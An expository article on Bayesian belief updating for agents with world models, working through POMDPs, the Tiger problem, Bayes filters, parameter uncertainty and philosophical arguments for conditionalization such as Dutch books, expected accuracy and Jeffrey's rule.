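# Bayesian belief updating in agent world models: what it requires and where practical learners depart from it

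## What a belief is and how Bayes' rule changes it

Bayesian belief updating is the revision of probabilities by Bayes' rule as new evidence arrives. Statisticians use the rule to estimate unknown quantities, and engineers use it to track moving objects from noisy readings. In artificial intelligence, it describes how an agent (a robot, a program, or anything else that observes and acts) should form and revise its beliefs about the parts of its world that it cannot see. To apply the rule, the agent needs a set of possibilities that includes the truth, a correct account of how each possibility would produce the evidence, and enough computing power to evaluate them all. Real agents rarely have all of this, so they approximate, which introduces errors.

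### The agent and its world model

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with the example of a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots when it moves, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. After moving around, it might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of a floor but unable to tell whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh. If it kept only its best guess ("fourth floor"), it would lose the information that this guess is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and that a detour to read a sign on the wall might therefore be worthwhile.

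The *hidden state* is whatever is currently true of the world that the agent can't observe directly. The agent's *belief state* is a probability distribution over hidden states, given everything it has observed and done. It assigns each possible state a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. The agent needs a *world model* to compute these probabilities from its observations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines a world model as a pair of rules, one for which states produce which observations and one for how the agent's actions change the state. Either rule can be wrong about the world. In Levine's example, a delivery drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone can reason correctly from its map and still leave a pizza in traffic.

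Researchers call a task of this kind a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states, actions and observations, along with three functions: the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$, the probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Kaelbling and colleagues, who took the formalism from operations research, split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief state, and a policy, which maps the belief state to an action. The policy doesn't need the agent's history as a separate input, because a correctly computed belief state already contains all the information in that history about the present state.

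### The rule in two forms

Let $h$ be a hypothesis about the hidden state and $e$ a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule is

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}, \qquad P(e) = \sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h').$$

$P(h)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. $P(e \mid h)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis. $P(h \mid e)$ is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. The denominator is the probability the agent gave the evidence before seeing it, which is the sum of the likelihood times the prior over every hypothesis. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

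When there are two hypotheses to compare, the denominator cancels and leaves the odds form:

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid e)}{P(h_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid h_1)}{P(e \mid h_2)}.$$

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If both hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the odds stay the same, however surprising the evidence is.

Bayes' rule relates probabilities that an agent holds at one moment. It follows from the definition of conditional probability and is not in dispute. *Conditionalization* is the further rule that, on learning $e$, the agent should adopt its old $P(h \mid e)$ as its new probability for $h$. This is a claim about how opinions should change over time, and algebra alone does not establish it.

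### The Tiger problem

The standard small example comes from *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, who adapted it from an older puzzle. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. In the 1998 version, the agent receives 10 for opening the rewarding door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Listening correctly identifies the tiger's side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

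The agent starts with a belief of 0.50 that the tiger is on the left. It listens and hears the tiger on the left. That report has probability 0.85 if the tiger is there and 0.15 if it is not, so the posterior is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.50}{0.85 \times 0.50 + 0.15 \times 0.50} = 0.85.$$

The odds form makes it easy to update on a sequence of reports. Each report of "left" multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each report of "right" divides them by the same amount. Two matching reports raise the belief in the reported side to about 0.97, while two conflicting reports cancel and return it to 0.50. Because the order of the reports does not affect the result, the belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

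If $p$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $10p - 100(1-p)$, which is $110p - 100$. This is positive only when $p$ exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91.

| Lead of "left" over "right" reports | Odds on the left | Belief | Expected reward of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 5.67 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
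| 3 | 182 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

One report is therefore not enough, even though it makes the agent 85% sure. Kaelbling and colleagues put the boundary at 0.90 for an agent with one move left, because an agent that doesn't open a door must listen and lose 1, with no option to sit still and lose nothing. For an agent that plays indefinitely, the best policy they found is to listen until one side has two more reports than the other.

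It can also be better to keep listening when opening the door has a positive expected reward. When the same researchers cut the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the best policy became to wait for a lead of five. A lead of four already gives a belief of 0.92 and an expected reward of about 1.5 for opening the door, but listening again has a higher expected value. When to act therefore depends on the rewards and the agent's other options, as well as on the probabilities in its belief state.

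### Prediction and correction

While the agent listens, the tiger stays put, and the agent only has to take each report into account. In most worlds the hidden state changes between observations. The *Bayes filter* handles this with a two-step update. The agent first predicts how the state has changed, by pushing its old belief $b$ through the transition rule:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

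It then corrects the prediction by the new observation, which is Bayes' rule with $\bar b$ as the prior:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, \bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\, \bar b(s'')}.$$

Suppose that the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 between one report and the next. An agent that gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left must first account for a possible move. The tiger is now on the left if it was there and stayed, or if it was on the right and crossed, so the belief falls to $0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.78$. A second report of "left" then raises it to 0.95, compared with 0.97 if the tiger never moved. A report of "right" lowers it to 0.38, compared with 0.50, because the newer report now outweighs the older one. However many reports agree, the belief never rises above about 0.98, because each prediction step makes the agent less certain.

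It is easy to leave out the prediction step. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper omitted it, and warn that this gives a wrong posterior whenever the state can change. In the ordinary Tiger problem, the bug would have no effect while the agent only listened. After the agent first opened a door, it would keep its 0.97 belief about the tiger's location even though the tiger had just moved at random.

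The prediction step accounts for the agent's own action. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east, in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of the ordinary cells. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief across the four cells becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the last cell rises to 0.74. Not seeing the goal is evidence that the agent was not in the second cell, because moving east from there would probably have taken it to the goal.

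### Uncertainty about the model itself

So far the agent has known that its hearing is 85% reliable. Often an agent is unsure of such numbers, so it is uncertain about both the *state* (where the tiger is) and the *parameters* of its world model (how accurate its hearing is). As Levine notes for unknown dynamics, the agent can treat the parameters as additional unobserved parts of the hidden state, so Bayes' rule covers both. Each hypothesis then combines a side for the tiger with an accuracy for the agent's hearing, and the agent updates the probability of each combination as before.

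Suppose an agent considers accuracies of 85% and 60% equally likely, and thinks the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. The tiger does not move.

| Reports so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Belief that accuracy is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| left, left | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| left, right | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A single report gives the agent evidence about where the tiger is, but not about how accurate its own hearing is. If a second report agrees, the agent should become more confident in both the reported location and its hearing. If the second report conflicts with the first, the agent is as unsure about the tiger as it was at the start, but it should trust its hearing less. Doubt about the model also changes what the agent should do, because two agreeing reports now raise its belief about the tiger's location only to 0.86, short of the 0.91 it needs.

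*Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) studies a richer version of this problem, in which the agent must also learn how accurate its hearing is. The agent's prior was equivalent to having heard five correct reports and three wrong ones for each side, an expected accuracy of 62.5%, while the true figure was 85%. If the agent could see the tiger, it could learn by counting, and one more correct report would raise the estimate to six out of nine. Because the tiger is hidden, the agent cannot know which count to raise, so its belief is a mixture of possible counts, each with its own probability. When a door opens, the tiger's position resets, but the agent keeps what it has learned about its hearing. Over 100 episodes, using approximate versions of the update, both its estimate of the accuracy and its rewards improved.

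Unlike a state, a fixed parameter does not change over time, so the prediction step leaves the belief about it unchanged and evidence about it can accumulate without limit. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) explain in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* that the prior matters a great deal while data are scarce and very little once they are plentiful. For finite sets of parameters, and for smooth families with finitely many dimensions, the posterior converges on the true value if the prior gave some probability to every neighbourhood of it. If several values would generate the data equally well, the posterior keeps a peak at each of them, and according to the paper any one of these peaks is enough for predicting future observations.

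That reassurance does not apply to every decision. If the tiger is on the left and the agent's hearing is right 85% of the time, the reports follow the same pattern as if the tiger were on the right and the agent's hearing were right 15% of the time. An agent whose prior gives these two cases equal probability could learn to predict the next report as well as possible, but it would never learn which door to open, however long it listened.

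### What an agent can expect of its own beliefs

An agent can work out in advance what each possible report would do to its belief. From 0.50 it will go to 0.85 or to 0.15 with equal probability, and the average of those is 0.50. From 0.85, a further report of "left" has probability $0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745$ and leads to 0.97. A report of "right" has probability 0.255 and leads back to 0.50. The average is 0.85, exactly where the agent stands already. This is the *martingale property*: a Bayesian's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. The proof is one line,

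$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(h \mid e) = \sum_e P(h, e) = P(h).$$

The property rules out only a change that the agent can predict on average, because the agent should have made that change already. At 0.85, the agent should still expect to become more confident about three times in four, but the rise would be 0.12 and the less frequent fall would be 0.35, so the two balance. The property also applies only while the hypothesis stays the same. With the moving tiger, the fall from 0.85 to 0.78 was perfectly predictable, but this doesn't violate the property, because 0.85 was the probability that the tiger was on the left at one moment and 0.78 is the probability that it is there at the next.

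Updating by Bayes' rule does not guarantee that an agent's beliefs fit the world. An agent is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the things to which it gives 80% are true. Suppose an agent's hearing is 85% accurate and it listens once in each of a thousand games. The reported side will be correct about 850 times. If the agent knows its accuracy, it will give that side 0.85 and be well calibrated. If it takes the accuracy to be 62.5%, it will give that side 0.625 and be poorly calibrated, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. Calibration is not sufficient for a good belief either, since an agent that ignored every report and always answered 0.50 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose a door.

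Calibration sets beliefs against outcomes. To set one distribution against another, researchers mostly use the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how badly a distribution $s$ stands in for a distribution $r$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, s) = \sum_z r(z) \log \frac{r(z)}{s(z)}.$$

Levine explains the divergence through surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability an observer gave to what happened. The divergence is the average extra surprise of an observer who believes $s$ when $r$ is the true source. It is zero only when $r$ and $s$ are the same. If the right belief about the tiger is 0.85 and the agent has stayed at 0.50, the divergence is 0.27 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; base 2 gives bits). Swapping the two beliefs gives 0.34 nats, so the divergence depends on their order.

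### Three claims in one phrase

Calling an agent Bayesian can mean that it stores probabilities and updates them explicitly. The state estimator of Kaelbling and colleagues does this. So does Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, which they tested on the Tiger problem, among others. The engine is a Bayes filter that runs outside a language model and passes it only the current posterior. An operator can read such an agent's belief at any moment.

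The phrase can also mean that the agent computes the probabilities implicitly. Some internal quantity holds the same information as those probabilities and changes as a posterior would, even though no component is labeled "belief". Some researchers interpret in-context learning this way, where in-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Such a claim needs evidence about the agent's internals.

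The weakest claim is that the agent behaves as if it updated by Bayes' rule. For example, Kaelbling and colleagues show how to turn the best policy for the Tiger problem into a small graph in which every node specifies an action and every report leads to another node. The agent keeps track of only its current node and stores no probabilities. Cassandra and colleagues observe that an agent with such a graph no longer needs a state estimator to choose optimally.

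The line between implicit and as-if updating is not sharp. The graph could be said to compute a posterior, since its nodes track the lead of one side over the other, and the lead fixes the odds. In practice, it differs from an explicit belief when the problem changes. If the accuracy of listening drops to 65%, an agent with an explicit belief can change one number in its world model and compute correct probabilities, though it will need a new policy for acting on them. The graph has the old accuracy built into its structure, with no separate number to correct. An agent following it would still open a door at a lead of two, when the tiger's position was only 78% certain.

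Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about mechanism. Levine makes this point about a theorem by Richens and Everitt. Under this theorem, an agent that performs well enough across many altered versions of its environment must act in a way that determines an approximate causal model of that environment. An outsider who knows the agent's utility can extract the model from its choices. The theorem does not establish whether the agent represents that model internally, or in what form.

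## Arguments that beliefs should follow Bayes' rule

Three arguments favor Bayesian updating over alternatives such as remembering something other than a belief state or moving probabilities by less than Bayes' rule prescribes. First, if an agent knows the model of its POMDP, the belief state contains everything in the history that bears on which action is best for reward. Second, an agent that plans to depart from conditionalization will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Third, such an agent should expect, by its own present probabilities, to end up with less accurate beliefs than if it conditionalized. All three arguments take the agent's hypotheses as given, so they don't guarantee good results when every hypothesis is false.

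### The belief state is enough for optimal action

The result about reward goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), which *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) cites for the claim that belief states suffice in a standard POMDP. The result assumes that the agent knows the transition, observation and reward functions, that the reward at each step depends only on the hidden state and the action, and that the agent wants to maximize expected total reward. Under these assumptions, some optimal policy uses the history only to compute the belief state.

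The proof works backwards from the last move. With one move left, the expected reward of action $a$ is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, which depends on the history only through the belief $b$. With two moves left, the agent must also consider what it will observe next and what it will then believe. The probability of each observation follows from $b$ and $a$, and the next belief $b'$ follows from $b$, $a$ and the observation $o$ by the Bayes filter. The value of the best continuation therefore depends only on $b$ again, and the same step works for any number of moves. For an agent that goes on indefinitely, the result is

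$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b') \Big],$$

where $V(b)$ is the value of holding belief $b$ and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the Tiger problem, "left, left, right" and "left" both produce a belief of 0.85, so nothing in the longer history could justify a different action.

The theorem shows that a belief state is enough to act optimally, not that an agent must have one. Chattopadhayay and Halder write both that any optimal policy based on the history must be expressible as a function of the belief, and that an optimal policy can always be chosen to be one. Only the second, weaker claim is true in general. Suppose the Tiger agent has two identical buttons for listening, and it presses one if the last report was "left" and the other if it was "right". The agent still earns the maximum, but its choice of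 button depends on the last report, which the belief doesn't record.

A belief state can also contain more than the agent needs. If the tiger may be male or female and the reward is the same either way, the full belief state covers four possibilities, but an optimal agent needs to distinguish only two. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) defines an "information state" as any summary of the history that is sufficient to evaluate performance and to predict its own next value. The belief state is one such summary, but simpler ones exist for some models of machine repair and for the control of linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

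The small graph that solves the Tiger problem without any probabilities is another such summary, but Kaelbling and colleagues know of no bound on how large such a graph may need to be in terms of the problem's size. A graph is also specific to one set of rewards, whereas the belief state suffices for every reward function on the same hidden states.

### What good performance forces an agent to know

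The sufficiency theorem leaves open whether an agent could perform well without any world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that it could not, under the following assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the full state. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals (such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there), or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

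Given such a policy, an observer can compute an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.105 when $n = 51$ and 0.024 when $n = 1{,}001$. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

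The observer extracts the model by giving the agent choices. To estimate how often a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, the observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. The agent can begin with one action and then produce the transition at most $k$ times in 20 attempts, or begin with another action and produce it more than $k$ times. Its first action shows which option it treats as more likely to succeed. If the true probability is 0.35, an optimal agent chooses "more than $k$" up to $k=6$ and "at most $k$" from $k=7$ onwards. From the value of $k$ at which the agent switches, the observer can estimate that the probability is near 7/20.

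Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. They also tested agents that break the theorem's main assumption by failing completely at some goals, using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

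This theorem is about world models, not belief updating, because nothing in the environment is hidden and so the agent has no belief state to maintain. Like the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, it does not establish whether the agent uses the model to plan.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and can't see the state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. But the proof relies on an agent that does no belief updating. After its first action, it ignores its observations and acts at random, which is still optimal because the goals have no deadline. It needs to know the transition probability only to choose that first action. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred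 to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a result that bears more directly on beliefs. The agent bets yes or no on what it will observe after a given sequence of actions, and its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible. Suppose a Tiger agent remembers only the latest report and must bet on whether opening the left door will reveal the tiger. The probability that it will is 0.97 after the reports "left, left" and 0.03 after "right, right, right, left". The agent's memory is the same in both cases, so it must bet the same way, and its average regret is about 48% however it randomises. Nayebi proves more generally that the more often an agent's memory fails to distinguish histories that call for opposite and confident bets, the higher its regret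 must be.

The theorem applies only to distinctions that the bets test, so an agent that never has to bet on the tiger's sex can forget it. Yes-or-no bets also require the agent to know only whether a probability is above or below one half. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for lotteries with different chances. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.0025, which means a typical error of 0.05 or less. An agent that performs this well must give nearly the same answers as a Bayesian to the questions its tasks test. It may use another method to get them, and its answers to other questions could be far off.

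### The betting argument

The next argument applies to an agent's opinions whatever its tasks. The philosopher David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The first premise is that an agent's probability for a proposition is the price at which it will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true. The second is that the agent has a rule that fixes in advance what it will believe after each thing it might learn. The third is that a rule is irrational if it leads the agent to accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. The conclusion is that a rational agent's rule must be conditionalization.

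Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.5 to a hypothesis $H$ and 0.5 to a piece of evidence $E$, with $P(H \mid E) = 0.8$. If it learns $E$, it plans to raise its probability for $H$ only to 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this plan offers the agent two bets before anyone knows whether $E$ is true, and a third transaction afterwards if $E$ is true.

| Transaction | Agent's cash flow if $E$ is true | Agent's cash flow if $E$ is false |
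|---|---|---|
| Agent buys a 1-unit bet on $H$ for 0.8, with a refund if $E$ is false | −0.8 | 0 |
| Agent buys a bet for 0.1 that pays 0.2 if $E$ is true | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Agent sells the bet on $H$ back for 0.6 after learning $E$ | +0.6 | no sale |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each price is fair by the agent's own probabilities at the time. The bet on $H$ has an 80% chance of paying if $E$ is true, and the agent gets its money back if $E$ is false. After learning $E$, the agent values the same bet at 0.6, so it will sell at that price. The side bet spreads the resulting loss of 0.2 so that the agent loses the same amount whether or not $E$ is true. In general, the guaranteed loss is $P(E)$ times the gap between the agent's conditional probability of $H$ given $E$ and the probability it plans to adopt after learning $E$. If the agent plans to move too far instead of too little, the bookmaker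 reverses every transaction.

An agent that conditionalizes cannot be led through a series of trades that loses money in every case. Its present price for a bet equals the average of its later prices, by the martingale property, so any series of trades at its own prices has an expected value of zero under its present probabilities. A series that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value.

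The bookmaker must know the plan, because the direction of the first bets depends on whether the agent will end up above or below 0.8. The bookmaker therefore can't exploit an agent with no fixed rule. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that rationality doesn't require an agent to have a rule, but that an agent that adopts one should adopt conditionalization. This limitation matters less for software than for people, because anyone who can read a program's update rule knows its plan.

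An agent that foresees the whole sequence of bets can also turn down the first one. But it then rejects a bet that it considers fair, because it expects to misprice it later, so its plan still conflicts with its own judgement.

David Christensen raised a deeper objection in 1991. A bookmaker can profit in the same way from two people who disagree, by selling a bet to one and buying it from the other, but nobody concludes that the two people are irrational. A guaranteed loss from bets made at two different times therefore shows a fault in the agent only if it has a reason to agree with its later self. The betting argument is stronger against an agent that plans to violate Bayes' rule than against one that changes its mind, because the planner's views conflict at a single time. It holds both that $H$ would be 80% likely given $E$ and that it should treat $H$ as 60% likely on learning $E$.

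A plan like this can cost an agent money even without a bookmaker. Suppose that after learning $E$ the agent may pay 0.7 for a 1-unit bet on $H$. An agent that assigns $H$ a probability of 0.8 accepts and one that assigns it 0.6 declines, so the plan to stop at 0.6 gives up $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.7) = 0.05$ in expectation. If the price were 0.5 or 0.9, both would make the same choice. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a general proof by the philosopher P. M. Brown. For each possible piece of evidence, conditionalization selects an action that is at least as good, by the conditional probabilities, as the action any other rule would select. Weighting the expected utility of each action by the probability of the evidence and summing gives the expected utility of the whole plan, which is therefore at least as high for conditionalization as for any other rule. This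 argument doesn't require the agent to announce anything, but it assumes that the value of an updating rule lies in the actions it leads to.

### The argument from expected accuracy

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) try to justify conditionalization by the quality of the beliefs it produces. They assume that an agent should choose the updating plan with the highest expected accuracy under its current probabilities, and prove that under certain conditions this plan is conditionalization.

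One condition is that the measure of accuracy is *strictly proper*, meaning that every set of probabilities expects itself to be more accurate than any alternative. The Brier score is a common example. An agent with probability $q$ for $H$ receives a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if $H$ is true and $q^2$ if it is false. If the probability of $H$ is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

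which is lowest only when $q = p$. In the betting example, the agent's present view is that $H$ has probability 0.8 if $E$ is true. Given $E$, it therefore expects a penalty of 0.16 from a belief of 0.8 and 0.20 from a belief of 0.6. Since $E$ has probability 0.5, the plan to stop at 0.6 adds 0.02 to the overall expected penalty.

The general proof takes the same steps. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* starts with strict propriety, which implies that the conditional probabilities $P(\cdot \mid E)$ have the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated using those same probabilities. The proof then rewrites this expectation in terms of the original probabilities, counting only the cases in which $E$ is true. To compare whole plans, an agent adds up the results for every possible $E$.

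Without strict propriety, the result fails. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, $1-q$ or $q$. Given $E$, the agent would expect a penalty of 0.32 from a belief of 0.8 and only 0.20 from a belief of 1, so it would plan to adopt a belief of 1. Under this measure, an agent at 0.8 would want to move to 1 even without new evidence. That is a good reason to reject the measure independently of whether it supports Bayes' rule, which addresses the objection that the argument picks its measure to get the desired answer.

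The possible pieces of evidence must also form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will be true and the agent will learn which. The addition at the end of the proof depends on this, because it must count each case exactly once. The Monty Hall puzzle shows what can happen when the evidence doesn't form a partition. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the agent picks door 1. A host who knows where the prize is then opens an empty door from the other two, choosing at random if both are empty. If he opens door 3 and the agent conditionalizes on "the prize is not behind door 3", its probability for door 1 rises to 1/2, although the prize is there only a third of the time.

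The mistake is to treat "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" as a partition, since both are true when the prize is behind door 1. "The host opens door 2" and "the host opens door 3" do form a partition, and conditionalizing on the one that happens gives the correct 1/3. The agent's expected Brier penalty for its belief about door 1 is 0.25 if it conditionalizes on where the prize is not, and 0.22 if it conditionalizes on which door the host opens. An agent should therefore update on having received a report, not just on the report's content. A Bayes filter does this when its likelihoods correctly describe how the reports arise.

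Greaves and Wallace's result uses expectations calculated from the agent's own probabilities, which could be badly wrong. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew removed this dependence in 2020. They add the penalty for the agent's prior to the penalty for its later belief. They prove that if the agent's plan does not update the prior by conditionalization, another prior and plan together have a lower total penalty in every possible case.

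The betting example illustrates this. The agent's prior gives 0.4 to $E$ and $H$ both being true, 0.1 to $E$ alone, 0.1 to $H$ alone and 0.4 to neither. The agent plans to believe $H$ to degree 0.6 after learning that $E$ is true and 0.2 after learning that it is false. An alternative prior gives the same four cases 0.355, 0.155, 0.095 and 0.395, with a plan to believe $H$ to degree 0.65 if $E$ is true and 0.2 if it is false. The table uses squared error, summed over the four cases, both before and after the agent learns whether $E$ is true.

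| What is true | Total penalty of the original | Total penalty of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ and $H$ | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| $E$ only | 1.860 | 1.850 |
| $H$ only | 2.420 | 2.405 |
| Neither | 0.620 | 0.605 |

The gains in accuracy are small, but the agent gets them whatever is true. With squared error, the bookmaker's stakes also give a direction in which moving the probabilities produces such gains, so the betting and accuracy arguments reveal the same fault. The alternative changes both the prior and the plan, so the theorem shows that the original prior and plan are inconsistent with each other, but not which one the agent should change.

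Even then, the argument about plans gives an agent no reason to correct itself if it fails to carry out its plan. Suppose the agent planned to conditionalize, which would have taken it to 0.8 after learning $E$, but it ended up at 0.6. By strict propriety, it now expects 0.6 to be more accurate than 0.8. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) returns to an argument that its author had devised with Hannes Leitgeb and later abandoned. In that argument, the agent evaluates its options after it learns the evidence, using an expected accuracy that counts only the cases compatible with that evidence. If the agent weights those cases by its old probabilities, conditionalization comes out best. A skeptic can still ask why an agent that has moved to 0.6 should keep using its old probabilities as weights.

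### When the evidence itself is uncertain

Conditionalization requires the agent to become certain of something, but often it isn't certain of anything it could name. Suppose a robot in an office building glimpses a sign in poor light. Let $E$ be "the sign reads 7" and $H$ be "this is the seventh floor". Some signs are in the wrong place, so $P(H \mid E) = 0.8$ and $P(H \mid \text{not } E) = 0.2$. The glimpse raises the probability of $E$ from 0.5 to only 0.7.

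The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The agent keeps its conditional probabilities and averages them using its new probabilities for the evidence:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P_{\text{new}}(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not } E).$$

Here the result is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. If the glimpse had made $E$ certain, the result would have been 0.8, as with ordinary conditionalization. The rule is correct only if the experience changes the probability of $H$ solely by changing the probability of $E$. If poor lighting were common on the seventh floor and rare elsewhere, the dim light would itself be evidence for $H$, and the robot could no longer keep 0.8 and 0.2 as the probabilities of $H$ given $E$ and given not-$E$.

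The results can depend on the order of the experiences. Suppose one glimpse puts the probability of $E$ at 0.7 and another puts it at 0.4. The later glimpse overwrites the earlier one, so the robot ends with a probability of 0.44 for $H$ if the 0.4 comes last and 0.62 if the 0.7 comes last.

Ordinary conditionalization doesn't have this problem. Learning $E$ and then $F$ leads to $P(H \mid E \text{ and } F)$, and so does learning $F$ and then $E$. The moving tiger is no exception, because "left at noon, right at one" and "right at noon, left at one" are different pieces of evidence.

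The order of the experiences doesn't matter if the agent describes each one by how much it multiplies the odds on $E$ instead of by the resulting probability. The first glimpse multiplied the odds by 7/3, from 1 to 7/3. The second multiplied them by 2/7, from 7/3 to 2/3. In either order, the final odds are 2/3 and the final probability of $E$ is 0.4. This amounts to ordinary Bayesian updating with a likelihood ratio for each experience, even though the agent has no sentence that describes exactly what it saw.

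The choice matters in practice for an agent with a learned perception module. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the sign reads 7, and an image classifier trained on equal numbers of 7s and other signs then reports a probability of 70%. If the robot adopts 70% as its new probability for $E$, its confidence falls even though the image is evidence for a 7. If it treats the report as a likelihood ratio of 7/3, the odds rise from 9 to 21 and its confidence rises to about 95%. The second method is correct if the classifier is calibrated on its training mix and its errors are independent of the robot's earlier evidence.

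To be Bayesian, an updating rule must do more than ignore the order of the evidence. In *Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating*, Chauvin (2021) considers agents whose beliefs may not be probabilities, and proves when relabelling those beliefs as probabilities would make the agent Bayesian. Apart from some technical assumptions, there are three conditions. The order of the evidence must not matter, different starting beliefs must never become the same after the same evidence, and repeating a piece of evidence must never return the agent to a belief it has already held.

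In one of Chauvin's examples, a woman describes the risk that her house will flood as "small", "some" or "real". After wet and dry months, she moves between these words as a Bayesian would move between probabilities of 1%, 3% and 8%. A man who calls the risk "high" after every rainy month and "low" after every dry one can't be Bayesian, whatever probabilities we assign to his words, because a second rainy month in a row doesn't change his belief. Setting the probability of $E$ to 0.7 after every glimpse of a certain kind breaks the conditions for the same reason. Meeting the conditions guarantees only that some set of likelihoods fits the agent's behaviour, and those likelihoods may not be accurate.

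### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey's rule still specifies how a change in some of an agent's beliefs should affect the rest. Jeffrey went further and defended what he called radical probabilism, which the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued for in a 2020 essay, *Radical Probabilism*. This position requires an agent's beliefs to obey the laws of probability at each moment, but it does not require every rational change to be conditionalization on something the agent has learned for certain. An agent might also change its probabilities after thinking for longer, without any new observation.

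A defender of strict conditionalization can reply that the agent always learns something for certain, such as the exact pattern of light on its camera, and should update on that. This is correct in principle, but it requires the agent to have assigned a likelihood to every such pattern in advance, which few agents could do.

Even without the demand, the betting argument applies when $E$ is a statement about the agent's own future beliefs. Let $E$ be "tomorrow my probability for $H$ will be 0.6". If the agent's present probability for $H$ given $E$ is 0.8, the bookmaker can make the same profit of 0.1 with the same transactions as before. To avoid this loss, the agent's present probability for $H$ given $E$ must also be 0.6. Philosophers call this requirement *reflection*, and it implies the martingale property without assuming any particular rule for updating.

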